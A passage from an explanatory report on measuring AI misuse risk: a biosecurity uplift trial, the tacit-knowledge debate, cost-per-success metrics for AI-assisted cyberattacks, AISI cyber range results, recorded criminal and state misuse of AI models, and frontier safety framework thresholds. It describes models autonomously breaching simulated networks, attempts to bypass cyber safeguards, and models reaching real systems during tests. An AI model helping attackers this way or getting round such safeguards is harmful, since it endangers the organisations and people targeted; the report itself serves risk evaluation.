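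The reanalysis matters most for what to expect from newer models. Rodriguez and colleagues found that 2026 models no longer made several of the serious mistakes that the 2025 models had made. The older models were also much worse at handling badly written questions, which novices are likely to ask. If all 60 people had made the right choices and 41% of them had then succeeded, roughly 25 of the 77 people in the model group (32%) would have completed the task, compared with 18% in the internet group. This assumes that everyone would have been as capable as the people who chose correctly, so the real gain would probably be smaller. Nobody has tested this estimate with new participants.

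It also changes how we should describe the gap between a model's best performance and the help people get from it. Users who don't know what to ask can leave much of a model's ability unused, but on this step, a more skilled user might also have received a wrong answer. An evaluator who attributed the whole gap to users would have expected user training to close it, when part of the solution was a better model.

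### Is tacit knowledge a barrier?

Tacit knowledge is skill that people find hard to put into words and learn mostly through practice. Biosecurity experts disagree about how much the need for it protects against attacks. If an attacker needs years of laboratory practice, even perfect written advice from a chatbot may not help much.

The trial provides some of the best evidence that this barrier is real. Unlike a real attacker, participants had a fully equipped laboratory and all the necessary materials from the start, and did not have to hide their work. Even so, 94% failed to complete the core tasks in eight weeks. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model, as we might expect if people needed to see a technique and not just read about it. Another 17 people failed at the DNA task after making the right choices. Romero-Severson and colleagues argue that a lack of skill,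 more than a lack of knowledge, often stops an untrained person, and that someone who can describe a procedure may still be far from able to carry it out.

Jia, Chandler Bostock and Mak (2026) argue the other side in *The Myth of the “Tacit Knowledge” Barrier*, published by SecureBio. They say the term “tacit knowledge” covers too many different things, and they arrange laboratory skills by how long they take to learn. Basic manual techniques take days with a supervisor and weeks without one. Carrying out a whole procedure in the right order, or recognising common problems, takes weeks to months. Adapting a procedure to different equipment or conditions takes months to years, and learning to diagnose undocumented failures takes years. They argue that people point to the years an expert needs and then assume that a novice needs them too, even though the simplest ways to misuse biology require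 only the basics.

They also point out that many people already have these basic skills. American universities awarded about 131,500 degrees in biological and biomedical sciences in 2022, and about 7,500 students a year take part in iGEM, an international competition in engineering living things. This shows that ordinary people can learn laboratory work, but it is weaker evidence about someone who has to learn alone and in secret, because most of these people had teachers and teammates.

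The trial gives more direct evidence on that, and some of it favours Jia and colleagues. The researchers had expected growing cells to be difficult because people traditionally learn it from a mentor, yet 55% of the internet group managed it without a mentor or an AI model. The low success rate on the other core tasks is also less reassuring than it seems, because thirty-nine four-hour sessions add up to only 156 hours, or about four weeks of full-time work. If learning a whole procedure takes weeks to months, we should expect most people to fail in that time, even if nearly all would eventually succeed.

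The trial therefore can't settle the argument. A lack of basic laboratory skill looks more like a delay than a permanent barrier, and a determined attacker might spend much longer than eight weeks of part-time work. The two sides still disagree about whether the easiest route to serious harm also requires expert judgement. That depends on the details of particular weapons, which would be dangerous to publish, so outsiders can't easily check either side's answer.

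SecureBio has argued for one side of this dispute, and Mak worked on both the essay and the reanalysis. The count of 29 comes from participants' notebooks, so this doesn't affect it, but other researchers should judge for themselves how much of the failure to attribute to the models.

Models may improve fastest at the skills that take people longest to learn. By late 2025, the best models scored almost 90% higher than human experts on AISI's questions about what to do when an experiment goes wrong. In mid-2025, models also began to beat experts on questions that included photographs of the kind a novice might take. A model that can look at a failed experiment and explain the problem provides some of the judgement that a mentor would, but it can't supply the manual skill.

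AISI has also reported that novices in its internal studies can succeed at hard laboratory tasks with a model, and that those who interacted with the model more were more likely to succeed. AISI didn't say how well similar people did without a model. People who keep trying also tend to ask more questions, so persistence might explain both the questions and the success. In Active Site's trial, people who used the models more were not clearly more likely to succeed at growing cells.

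### Why did benchmark scores promise more?

In early 2025, OpenAI's o3 outperformed 94% of virologists on troubleshooting questions in their own specialities, according to an essay by one of the trial's co-authors that METR (2026) published. A few months later, novices who could use o3 and its rivals were no more likely to complete the core tasks than novices with a search engine. An estimate of the help to novices based only on the benchmark scores would have been far too high.

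Part of the explanation is that experts write the questions. They use the right technical terms and include the details that matter, while a novice may not know which details to include or notice when an answer is wrong. Many participants also didn't use helpful features. About 40% of the model group never uploaded a picture, though doing so might have helped a model identify what had gone wrong. The model group's confidence in the models fell between the second and eighth weeks, while the internet group became more convinced that a model would have helped them.

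The researchers say that benchmarks may exaggerate how useful models are to untrained people, and that their own trial may understate what practised users could achieve. Participants could use the models only during the sessions and could not study at home, but an attacker would face neither limit. Other people may also build tools that make a model easier to use. The researchers therefore caution against treating their results as an estimate of the worst that a model could enable.

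The result applies to models from mid-2025. OpenAI released GPT-5 more than halfway through the trial, and the mistakes that Rodriguez and colleagues found in the older models are already less common. No trial of similar size seems to have tested 2026 models in a laboratory. Most of the newer evidence comes from computer-based tests of the models alone, without novices.

Those tests have mixed results. SecureBio's *How frontier AI models perform on viral DNA assembly tasks* compares models with biologists who have PhDs. The models did as well or better on computer tasks with well-documented procedures but were more uneven on tasks that called for creativity. *LabBench* (Reilly, Damon and McKinnon, 2026), which is unrelated to the older LAB-Bench, gave models the records that laboratories had at 20 real decision points and asked what to do next. The best two, GPT-6 Astra and Claude Opus 5.5,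 met only about 41% of the marking criteria. They interpreted earlier experiments well but rarely chose the right next one.

A one-sentence hint was enough to show that the models had the necessary knowledge. An experienced scientist could give that hint without thinking about it, but a novice probably couldn't, so experts may benefit more from the models. However, the marking scheme treats what the laboratory actually did as the right answer, and another choice might sometimes have worked as well.

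Evaluators are also trying to make their tests more like laboratory work. Ellison, Lee and colleagues (2026), in *Interpreting Dual-Use Biology Benchmarks for Frontier AI*, a RAND study, found that many existing questions no longer provide new information about the best models, and that recent gains are mostly on the hardest questions. OpenAI's *Measuring how AI agents handle everyday wet-lab science* introduced 100 tasks in November 2026 that use raw, ambiguous experimental data, where older tests used tidy charts chosen for publication. Turner (2026), in *Biosecurity Evals in the GPT-6.2 System Card*, describes a test that measures how much of a simulated laboratory project a model can carry out by itself. These tests are better proxies for what a model can do, but they can't replace a trial with people because they don't measure what happens when a novice tries to use the answer, which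 is where the trial found the largest surprise.

### How often would trials have to run?

The METR essay proposes running a large trial about every six months and using benchmarks to assess each new model in between. Trials are too slow to run for every release. Developers often have only days or weeks between finishing a model and deciding whether to release it, and four leading models came out while Active Site's trial was under way. The periodic trials can show how well a benchmark predicts what people achieve, so evaluators know how far to trust it on the next model.

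Money doesn't seem to be the main obstacle. Active Site's trial cost $1.9 million, compared with about $2.9 million for LAB-Bench, but it took four people more than a year to set up and run. Most of the cost is fixed, so adding another model to a trial is fairly easy once the participants are there. Including an older model alongside a new one would be especially useful, because researchers could separate progress in the models from differences between groups of novices.

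Repeating the same trial would still test only whether a model helps novices do laboratory work they could not do without it. METR's essay calls for new kinds of trial to test whether models help teams of experts. These would be harder to run because experts are hard to recruit and success at original research is hard to define. Until someone runs them, there will be little laboratory evidence about the trained attackers who need the least help.

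Waiting six months for a result is also safe only if the developer can still strengthen the safeguards afterward. A developer that plans to publish the weights would need the result before the release.

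## How reliable must a model be to help in a cyberattack?

A model that succeeds once in a hundred attempts may be good enough for some cyberattacks, because a failed attempt may cost the attacker a few dollars of computing power, and the attacker can often try again at once, on the same system or a different one. The same success rate would stop nearly everyone in a laboratory, where a failed attempt uses up materials and days of work. The participants in Active Site's trial, for example, had only eight weeks, so they could make a limited number of attempts at each task.

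Cyberattacks need no physical materials, and a model can carry out many of the steps itself, so the attacker's success rate is closer to the model's own than it is in laboratory work. The gap between what a model can do at its best and how much it actually helps an attacker should therefore be smaller, at least for attackers who have a scaffold that lets the model act.

Irregular's *When Success Rates Mislead* describes the kind of attacker who benefits most from easy retries. This attacker goes after many systems and doesn't need to break into any particular one. A failed attempt often leaves the target's weakness open. Investigators have trouble proving who was responsible, and the attacker may not care about being publicly accused. Defenders have to pick out the real threats from failed attempts and ordinary traffic, and monitoring everything can cost them more than the attacks cost the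 attacker.

### Expected cost per success

Evaluators usually report a success rate, the share of attempts in which the model completes the task. Irregular proposes that they also report the expected cost per success, which is the total cost of all attempts divided by the number of successes. If an attempt costs *c* on average and a share *p* of attempts succeed, then:

*Expected cost per success* = (total cost of all attempts) / (number of successes) = *c* / *p*

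The first row below is Irregular's illustration, and the other two are results from a leading model of late 2025 on two of the firm's challenges.

| Task | Success rate | Average cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Illustration | 1% | $1 | $100 |
| Cryptography challenge | 1.7% | $3.81 | $224 |
| Network challenge | 4.16% | $40.18 | $965 |

Many criminals could afford all three costs in the table, even though the success rates seem low. Irregular argues that we should treat such challenges as practically solved. A higher success rate also doesn't always mean a lower cost per success. The model succeeded at the network challenge more than twice as often as at the cryptography challenge, but each success cost over four times as much, partly because Irregular allowed up to 1,000 steps per network attempt and only 100 per cryptography attempt.

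The cost of an attack has to include failed attempts. A successful attempt at the network challenge cost only $7.15 on average because the model stops when it reaches its goal, while failed attempts can run to the limit. Reporting only the cost of successful attempts would understate the attack's cost by a factor of more than 100.

The expected cost is an average, so an attacker may spend more or less than that. With a 1% chance of success per attempt, 100 attempts give about a 63% chance of at least one success. A 95% chance takes about 300 attempts, or $300 at $1 each. These figures assume that every attempt has the same chance of success and that the attempts don't affect one another. If the model lacks knowledge that a particular target requires, it may fail there every time, and the attacker would do better to try another target.

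The estimates can also be very uncertain when successes are rare. One success in 24 attempts would give a rate of 4.16%. If Irregular's figure came from such a result, the true success rate could plausibly be anywhere from 0.1% to 21%, and the expected cost from about $190 to $38,000. An evaluator would need many more than 24 attempts to say whether a small-time criminal could afford the attack.

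Irregular still treats a task that the model never completes as a likely limit on its capability, whatever the attempts cost. But it asks evaluators to report how much they spent before giving up, since a task still unsolved after $10,000 is very different from one abandoned after $2. Even a hundred failures don't prove that a model can't do a task, because they are compatible with a true success rate of almost 3%. At $1 per attempt, the expected cost of a success could then be as low as $34.

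### Why a fixed success rate can mislead

In its earlier work on capability levels, Irregular turned test results into a single number in a different way. Evaluators sort tasks by difficulty, run each one several times and plot the success rate at each level of difficulty. They choose a success rate in advance, such as 10%, and the model's capability level is the difficulty at which its results fall to that rate.

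Here is an invented example:

| Difficulty | Success rate | Cost per attempt | Expected cost per success |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 100% | $0.50 | $0.50 |
| 2 | 60% | $1 | $1.67 |
| 3 | 20% | $2 | $10 |
| 4 | 5% | $4 | $80 |
| 5 | 1% | $8 | $800 |

Someone with $1,000 could expect to succeed at a level 4 or level 5 task, even though a 10% cut-off puts the model's capability level between 3 and 4, which suggests that such tasks are beyond it. Both of Irregular's published challenges would also fall below a 10% cut-off.

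The cut-off method is simple and works well for tracking progress from one model to the next, but its 10% threshold isn't tied to any particular attacker. We can instead derive a threshold from an attacker's budget. Someone who has $1,000 and pays $40 per attempt can make 25 attempts, so they need a success rate of about 4% to expect one success. If attempts cost $1 each, they need only 0.1%. For this kind of attacker, the minimum sufficient capability therefore depends on the price of using the model.

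A new model can be more dangerous than an older one without being more capable if it is cheaper to use. Irregular gives the example of an attack that costs $100,000 with one model and $1,000 with a new, equally capable one. An evaluation that measured only success rates would not show this difference.

In July 2026, AISI's *How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?* compared the costs of open and closed models on tasks that both could complete every time. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5 cost $12.50 per task, while DeepSeek V4-Pro, an open-weight model, cost $0.28. At those prices, V4-Pro could fail 97 times out of 100 on a similar task and still cost less per success than Opus 4.5. An attacker might pay more or less, because these figures use the developers' advertised prices and AISI didn't run the open models through their developers' own services.

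A low price doesn't help if a model can't do the task at all. On The Last Ones, AISI's simulated attack on a company network, V4-Pro didn't get as far as Claude Sonnet 4.5, which was seven months older and not the best model of its time.

### When one failure is too many

Some attackers can't keep trying. If a state targets one particular live system, a failed attempt can have legal or political consequences. It can also alert the defenders, who may then strengthen the system or close that route permanently. Irregular says that in these cases a very high chance of success within a few attempts may matter more than cost.

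The table shows the success rate per attempt that an attacker would need for a 90% chance of succeeding at least once, if the attempts are independent.

| Attempts before the defenders react | Success rate needed per attempt |
|---|---|
| 1 | 90% |
| 3 | 54% |
| 10 | 21% |
| 100 | 2.3% |
| 1,000 | 0.23% |

The same task can thus require a reliability of 90% or well under 1%, depending on how many attempts the attacker gets. Only attackers near the bottom of the table could realistically make the 367 attempts that Wallace and colleagues estimated for gpt-oss. An evaluator who knows only the model's success rate can't tell whether that rate is high enough.

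Safeguards can also limit retries. In September 2026, OpenAI reported that Astra refused 91.5% of requests in tests of attempts to bypass its cyber safeguards, up from 59% for the earlier GPT-5.6 Sol. If every request had the same independent chance of getting through, an attacker would need about 12 tries on average with Astra, compared with between two and three with Sol, which would do little to deter them. But OpenAI also applies stricter limits to accounts it considers high-risk, so repeated failures may make the next attempt harder. Such account limits don't apply to a model that runs on the attacker's own computers.

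Irregular acknowledges other limits on its measure. A skilled group that invests in good tools may pay less per attempt than the evaluators did, while a novice who can't reproduce the evaluators' setup may pay more. Prices also fall, so an attack that costs $500 today might cost $50 in a year. Irregular suggests repeating the tests regularly or reporting the number of tokens as well as the price, so that readers can update the figure. It also recommends adding a safety margin to account for attackers with better methods.

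Most test systems have no active defenders, and this is the hardest of these limits to fix. Defenders would make the model fail more often and each attempt more expensive, but nobody can work out by how much from a test without them. A figure such as $965 is best understood as the cost of completing the test. A real attack could cost far more, or less if the target is easier than the test, as many are.

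### How far have models come?

AISI's time horizons on its narrow cyber tasks, which assume an 80% success rate, have lengthened quickly. In May 2026, AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* gave a time horizon of 16 minutes for Claude Sonnet 4.5, which Anthropic released in September 2025, with a budget of 2.5 million tokens per task. AISI estimated in November 2025 that time horizons were doubling every eight months. By February 2026, it had shortened its estimate of the doubling time to 4.7 months. Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5 then did much better than either trend predicted.

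The estimates depend partly on limited data. Only six of the tasks take an expert eight hours or more, and AISI timed human experts on little more than a third of all the tasks, relying on experts' estimates for the rest. The trend doesn't seem to depend on any one model, though, since the February estimate stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months when any single model was left out. METR's separate measurements of software engineering tasks imply a doubling time of about 4.2 months.

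An 80% success rate is a sensible standard for comparing models, but an attacker who can easily retry needs far less. The length of task a model completes one time in fifty must be longer than its 80% time horizon, and may be the relevant measure for a patient criminal. AISI does not publish time horizons at such low success rates. They would be hard to estimate because evaluators would have to run very long tasks many times.

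Results on simulated networks have changed even faster. In its May tests, AISI gave each model ten attempts at each network. A newer version of Mythos Preview completed The Last Ones six times and a second simulation, Cooling Tower, three times. No model had completed Cooling Tower before. GPT-5.5 completed The Last Ones three times. AISI notes that the earlier version of Mythos Preview it tested did worse, so an evaluation can go out of date even when the developer hasn't released a new model.

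These networks were small and undefended, so AISI built harder ones. AISI's *GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6.2 Astra solve Zero Energy* (1 December 2026) announced results from the hardest so far, Zero Energy, which simulates the network of a company that does sensitive commercial research. It has much stronger security than The Last Ones, and AISI did not deliberately leave a way in. The models received a goal but no instructions on how to reach it.

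| Model | Completed attempts | Successes | Median time | Median cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Sol | all failed | 0 | – | – |
| GPT-6 Astra | 11 | 11 | 42.6 hours | $429 |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 12 | 12 | 15.4 hours | $168 |

The attempt counts come from EconoTimes' *OpenAI’s GPT-6.2 Astra Completes All 12 Tests* (2026), which reports that a fault in the test equipment stopped GPT-6 Astra's twelfth attempt. The times and costs come from Zorz's *AI models crack AISI's hardened cyber range* (2026).

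If a model never fails, its expected cost per success is the average cost of an attempt. Twelve successes in twelve attempts are compatible with a true success rate as low as about 74%, but even that rate would add little to the cost. Reliability on this task rose from zero to nearly complete between one model and its successor, so an evaluator watching for a success rate of 1%, then 5%, then 10% would have had no warning.

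### What the tests leave out

Zero Energy had software that automatically blocks some attacks, but no security team and no person or AI to respond during an attack. AISI had turned off the models' safeguards. It had also turned off one of the operating system's protections, which did not work well in the simulation. The systems lacked security updates from September 2026 onwards. A mistake in the network's setup also gave the models an easier starting position than AISI had intended.

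AISI's network was also smaller than most real ones, had no real users and did not use cloud services, which most organisations now rely on. Some differences probably made the task easier, but others may have made it harder. For example, the network had none of the old, unmaintained systems that real companies often have.

AISI also says that the models might have done better with stronger scaffolds, more computing power or a person guiding them. The models worked by themselves, and AISI did not test how far an attacker would get with their help. So the test shows what a model can do alone against a well-built network that nobody is watching. It is weaker evidence about a spy who has to stay hidden, or an ordinary criminal who picks easier targets.

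*Assessing GPT-6 Astra* describes a September test by Irregular in which Astra had an average success rate of 100% on individual tasks, both in simulated network attacks and in finding and exploiting software flaws. GPT-5.6 Sol had scored 94% and 85%, respectively. But Astra was hardly better than Sol at avoiding detection, the skill an attacker most needs when even one failure is too many. Astra scored 52% on tasks testing that skill, and Sol scored 51%. Irregular concluded that Astra could pose a meaningful risk to real systems, but it did not see the model succeed against a fully hardened target.

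The two organisations tested different targets, so this need not conflict with AISI's result, even though AISI also describes Zero Energy as hardened. "Hardened" has no agreed definition, so a developer or regulator that uses it in a threshold would have to say which protections it means and whether anyone is defending the system.

Scores also depend on how old the software flaws in the test are. According to noze's *GPT-6 Astra*, a commentary on OpenAI's published results, the model scored 100% on ExploitBench, a test of exploiting flaws, but only 39% on a version rebuilt with flaws from the previous three months. The second figure better measures how well the model handles unfamiliar flaws. The first may be more useful for judging the danger from ordinary criminals, because many organisations are slow to fix flaws that have been public for years.

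### What have attackers done with AI?

Recorded attacks can be used to check the tests because they involve real targets and defenders. Two of the best-known cases come from Anthropic's investigations of how people misused Claude in 2025. *Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) summarises both.

In the first case, a criminal with limited technical skill used an AI coding agent to steal data from 17 organisations in about a month and demanded ransoms of up to $500,000. The AI checked thousands of possible entry points, did much of the technical work and wrote the ransom notes. This closely matches Irregular's description of an attacker who can retry cheaply. The criminal did not need any particular organisation to be vulnerable, and one ransom payment could have covered the cost of many failed attempts.

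The second case, which Anthropic reported in November 2025, was an espionage campaign by a Chinese state-sponsored group against targets that included government agencies and technology companies. Anthropic found that AI carried out 80–90% of the tactical work with little human oversight. The group was willing to rely on a model this heavily, even though we might expect low reliability to be a serious problem for a state group attacking sensitive targets.

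We don't know the model's success rate in either case. But AISI's tests suggest that the models of the time were far from reliable on long tasks. Sonnet 4.5 had a time horizon of 16 minutes, though that estimate used a small budget and so understates what the models could do. The attackers evidently did not need a model that could complete a whole attack by itself four times out of five. They could divide the work into shorter pieces and step in when something went wrong. An unreliable model is much more useful when a person can recognise a failure and restart it from the last good step.

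Britain's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) has a wider view because it hears from victims as well as developers. On 24 November 2026, it said it had seen "a marked rise" since September in attacks that used AI. According to *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks* (Martin, 2026), the attackers mostly combined publicly available attack software, originally designed for testing an organisation's own security, with cheap open models or with access to closed models through illegal resellers. One of these attack tools was reportedly used in a recent attack on the European Commission.

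The NCSC found nothing new in the weaknesses the attackers exploited, and said that the tools gave a typical attacker no new capability. But it did describe an uplift, because compared with people working without them, the tools were faster, searched more thoroughly, learned immediately from failures and cost little to run on a large scale. The tools were also noisy and so easy to detect, though the NCSC warned that future tools might be quieter. Organisations could have prevented nearly all the attacks with ordinary good security.

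This supports the case for measuring cost. The attackers' advantage was making many attempts at low cost, which a test of whether a model can do something new would have missed. It also fits Irregular's finding on detection, because noise is much less of a problem for attackers who can move on to the next target than for those who need to stay hidden.

Irregular expected unsophisticated attackers to pay more because they couldn't reproduce a good scaffold. With ready-made tools, they no longer have to build one.

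### How capable were the attackers' models?

We can't say exactly how capable a model the attackers needed, because the NCSC has not named the ones they used. If most of the attackers were using cheap open models, they needed no more capability than those models had by the autumn. In July, AISI found that GLM-5.2, then the most capable open-weight model for cyber tasks, performed about as well as the best closed models from four to seven months earlier. It got stuck partway through The Last Ones, AISI's test of a complete attack. A model that fails this test may therefore still be good enough for many real attacks.

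Attackers may have had access to a better model. *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (July 2026) placed this Chinese model significantly below the most recent leading models. But TechInformed reported that Kimi K3 had completed a simulated network attack and that its safeguards did not stop it from attempting offensive operations. Its developer, Moonshot, has since released the weights. Attackers could also have used stronger closed models through resellers.

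Other evidence suggests that basic skills are often enough. In the summer of 2026, models from Google, Anthropic, OpenAI and Meta reached real systems during security evaluations. *AI is set to help cyber attackers much more than defenders* (Martin, 2026) reports that most of them got in by basic means. These were accidents in testing, not criminal attacks, but at least some organisations had evidently left their systems open to simple methods.

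A successful attack shows that the model was good enough for that attacker and that target. A weaker model might also have succeeded, so recorded cases can give only an upper limit on the minimum sufficient capability. They also don't show what the same people would have done without AI. The extortionist who attacked 17 organisations had limited skill, which makes it less likely that they could have done so without AI, but there was no comparison group, and criminals can buy tools or hire help.

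### What the recorded cases hide

Anthropic can see only how people misuse its own models. The law firm Mishcon de Reya points out that more sophisticated attackers may use open models or other companies' services to avoid Anthropic's monitoring, so its data probably understate what the most capable attackers are doing. Developers also choose to publish the most striking cases. To know how reliable a model was, we would need to count the people who asked it for help and got nowhere, but those cases are unlikely to be published.

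Victims notice attacks that fail noisily or cause damage, and they can't always tell whether the attacker used AI. If noisy tools are easier to spot, the NCSC's evidence will overrepresent them. Its finding that the attacks were not novel is good evidence about the attacks that people detected and reported, but a quiet attack by a state with a much better model might not appear in the figures for years, if ever.

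Incident reports also arrive late. When the NCSC published its annual review on 3 November, *UK faces ‘unprecedented rise’ in cyberattacks in coming months, warns cyber chief* (Martin, 2026) reported that experts had not yet seen a rise in attacks to match the large number of software flaws that companies were finding and fixing. Three weeks later, the NCSC said that AI-assisted attacks had been rising since September. The lack of reported attacks in October therefore did not prove that the models were safe, because the rise had already begun.

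An earlier NCSC forecast to 2027 has held up fairly well so far. It expected AI to increase the number and impact of attacks by improving existing methods rather than creating new ones. It also expected most groups to adapt commercial and open models, with only the most capable states able to use AI's full potential. The second expectation may not hold for much longer. In AISI's Zero Energy test, the models carried out their own security research and devised new techniques when they got stuck, for a few hundred dollars per attempt. The NCSC's *A major step change in AI's offensive cyber capability demands a response* (2026), published in response on the same day as AISI's results, says that these models' progress changes the risk for every organisation.

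Models have therefore now done more in tests than in recorded attacks. This is probably both because the tests exaggerate the danger by leaving out defenders and because safeguards have kept most attackers from using the best models. If open models keep lagging closed ones by several months, we may find out during 2027 how much of the difference was due to attackers' lack of access.

### Combining the evidence

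Success rates, costs, defences and attackers' behaviour all affect the risk, and no single test measures them all. Jackson and colleagues, at the University of California, Berkeley, argue that existing cyber thresholds mostly don't account for this. Companies tend to treat thresholds as yes-or-no and focus on novel attacks, so they may overlook gradual changes in common ones. The NCSC's findings ten months later suggest this worry was reasonable.

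One proposal is to use Bayesian networks, which are diagrams with arrows showing which uncertain factors affect which others. Each factor, such as a model's ability or the strength of a defence, has several possible states, each with a probability. When new evidence changes one probability, a computer recalculates the rest.

Here is a small invented network with two causes and one result. The table gives the chance that an attack succeeds in each situation.

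| | No active defenders | Active defenders |
|---|---|---|
| Model can do long tasks | 40% | 10% |
| Model cannot do long tasks | 5% | 1% |

Suppose we think there is a 60% chance that the model can do long tasks, and half of all targets have active defenders. The overall chance of success is then about 16%. If a new test makes us 95% sure that the model can do long tasks, the chance of success rises to about 24%. If the share of targets with active defenders later rises to 90%, the chance of success falls to about 12%, below the original 16%, even though we are more certain that the model is capable.

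A real network would have many more parts. Test results could inform the parts about the model's ability, and incident reports could inform those about attackers and defences. Where there are no data, experts would supply estimates, and experts with better reason to be confident would get more weight. Analysts could also work backwards from a recorded attack to its most likely causes, or find which capability would increase the risk most if it suddenly improved.

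The method lets everyone see the assumptions and argue about them. A company that says a model is safe because defenders will stop most attacks would have to estimate the share they will stop. But the result depends on the accuracy of such estimates, and Jackson and colleagues acknowledge that data on AI-assisted attacks are scarce and that experts often disagree. Security companies, which supply much of the evidence, may exaggerate threats to sell their products. Networks also tend to simplify, for example by treating each step as a complete success or a complete failure, and they go out of date unless someone maintains them.

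Jackson and colleagues illustrate the idea with phishing, which uses fraudulent messages to trick people, but do not set a threshold. Nobody has yet shown that such a network can predict real attacks. Jackson and colleagues suggest testing whether one would have predicted cases such as the two Anthropic reported in 2025. This would be useful, but the network's builders would have to use only information from before the attacks, even though they already know what happened.

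Even an accurate network would give only a probability of harm. Someone would still have to decide how much risk is too much, which Jackson and colleagues regard as a question for society rather than statistics. At present, AI developers mostly decide this themselves.

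## Where do published safety frameworks draw the line?

In their safety frameworks, developers set out how much risk they will accept. Twelve companies have published one, and according to METR's *Common Elements of Frontier AI Safety Policies*, most describe dangerous capability levels and use test results to decide whether a model has reached them. The frameworks began as voluntary policies, but GovAI's *Anthropic’s RSP v3.0* notes that they have since served as a foundation for laws in California, New York and the European Union.

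Developers revise these frameworks often. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) reached version 3.4 in July, and Anthropic still listed that version as current on 2 December. Google DeepMind's *Frontier Safety Framework* (2026) and the second version of Meta's *Advanced AI Scaling Framework* both date from April 2026. OpenAI last updated its Preparedness Framework in April 2025 and was reportedly revising it in August 2026, but OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026), published that month, repeats the framework's highest cyber threshold almost word for word.

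### Thresholds for chemical and biological weapons

The table gives the main thresholds for chemical and biological weapons. Google DeepMind's also covers radiological and nuclear weapons.

| Threshold | Who gets the help | How much help | What harm | Compared with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, known weapons | People with "basic technical backgrounds", such as a science degree | "Significantly help" them make or obtain a weapon and use it | "Serious potential for catastrophic damages" | Not stated |
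| Anthropic, novel weapons | A well-resourced team | Replace a world-leading specialist | Comparable to COVID-19 or worse | For example, only the best AI models of 2023 |
| OpenAI, High | "Novices" with a basic relevant background | "Meaningful counterfactual assistance" that enables them to create the threat | Known biological or chemical threats | Tools available in 2021 |
| OpenAI, Critical | An expert, or nobody if the model can do all the work | Enable the expert to develop the threat, or produce it without human intervention | A highly dangerous new threat or, if the model works alone, a regulated one | Not stated |
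| Google DeepMind, uplift level 1 | "Low to medium resourced actors" | "Uplift" that adds to expected harm | "Severe scale" | No generative AI |
| Meta, lower-skilled groups | Small groups with low or moderate skill | "Substantially contribute" | Known medium-impact weapons | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |
| Meta, highly skilled groups | Well-resourced experts | "Substantially contribute" | High-impact weapons equivalent to known ones | Existing tools without general-purpose AI |

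Nearly every row describes help that would be enough for a particular kind of attacker, and none sets a figure for the model's best score. Google DeepMind comes closest to defining its thresholds as the minimum sufficient capability. It identifies the main ways a model could lead to severe harm, then defines its critical capability levels as "the minimal set of capabilities a model must possess" to do so.

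The companies still test for something close to peak capability. Meta, for example, assigns its risk levels "with maximum elicitation in mind", and OpenAI tries to measure everything its assumed attacker could get out of a model. On the invented scale, they compare their best estimate of *P* with *M*.

### Which attackers fall between the thresholds?

OpenAI, Anthropic and Meta define the least capable attacker mainly by skill, while Google DeepMind uses resources. A trained microbiologist with little money would fit Google DeepMind's description but would not be a novice under OpenAI's. A rich group with no scientists would fit only OpenAI's.

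Most of the companies also separate known weapons from new ones. *Frontier AI Biosafety Thresholds* (Frontier Model Forum, 2025) makes the same distinction when it describes how AI could lower the barriers to both. OpenAI's and Anthropic's thresholds for known weapons concern people with basic training, and their thresholds for experts mostly concern new weapons, so neither type of threshold clearly covers an expert who wants help with a known weapon.

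A model could therefore enable a trained microbiologist to build a known weapon without crossing the novice threshold. The companies could reply that someone who needs so little help can probably get it elsewhere. That may often be true, but it needs testing. A framework can cover this case, as Meta's does with a separate threshold for highly skilled groups.

Anthropic's threshold for novel weapons is the most specific about the attackers. Its example is a programme with millions of dollars and support from people with recent PhDs from leading universities. The model crosses the threshold if such a team could use it to do work, from designing the agent to releasing it, that would otherwise require one of perhaps a few hundred top specialists. An evaluator can at least ask what those specialists do and whether a model can replace them.

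Anthropic revised the threshold to this wording in May 2026 "to better track the threat model of concern" (Anthropic, 2026). The critic thezvi, in *Anthropic Risk Report*, objects that the new version covers only whether a model can substitute for scarce experts and leaves out other ways it could help. A model that made existing specialists ten times faster, for example, might not replace any of them. Anthropic had broadened its thresholds in March 2025 by adding one for models that could substantially help moderately resourced state programmes, but the 2026 policy has no separate threshold for such programmes.

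### What counts as enough help?

Differences in wording between frameworks could change how a model is judged. Suppose 1,000 novices try to make a weapon, and none would succeed without AI. If 1% succeed with a new model's help, the result is ten severe attacks.

The model crosses the threshold under Google DeepMind's definition because it adds to expected harm, which accounts for both the likelihood of an attack and the damage it does. It probably crosses Meta's too, because Meta says a model substantially contributes to an outcome if it is "a material factor" in it, and this model was a material factor in all ten attacks. OpenAI's wording is harder to apply because the model enabled ten novices to create a threat but not the other 990. Whether the model crosses Anthropic's threshold depends on whether a rise from 0% to 1% is significant help.

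OpenAI's High threshold also requires both that the model give novices more help than they could get from the tools of 2021 and that this help enable them to create the threat. Read strictly, this excludes a novice who gains a lot but still can't do the task, as well as one who could already do it. Anthropic's "significantly help" could cover the novice who could already do it, since help might make their attack faster or more likely to work.

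None of these thresholds specifies how much help is "significant", "meaningful" or "substantial". Google DeepMind's cyber threshold is almost circular, since it requires "sufficient uplift" to produce additional expected harm at severe scale. Defining a threshold by its consequences is reasonable, but an evaluator can't tell from this definition what result to look for.

Most of the frameworks also define harm vaguely. OpenAI is the exception, counting harm as severe if thousands of people die or are gravely injured, or if economic damage reaches hundreds of billions of dollars. Google DeepMind gives no figures for "severe". In April 2026 it added a lower "tracked" level for attacks that could cause significant but not severe harm. Flynn, King and Dragan (2025) explain in *Strengthening our Frontier Safety Framework*, a post that Google DeepMind updated to cover the change, that the new level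 should help the company spot less extreme risks sooner.

Meta has changed its standard the most. Under its first framework, from February 2025, the main test was whether a model would "uniquely enable" an attack, meaning that the model was the essential controlling factor. If an attacker could have used any of three similar models, none of them uniquely enabled the attack, but the one used may have contributed substantially. The new standard is substantial contribution, so it should cover more models.

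A model can now cross the threshold more easily, but crossing it restricts Meta less than before. For high-risk models, the instruction changed from "Do not release" to "Deploy with mitigations", and for critical-risk models it changed from "Stop" to "Develop with Mitigations".

### Cyber thresholds without an attacker

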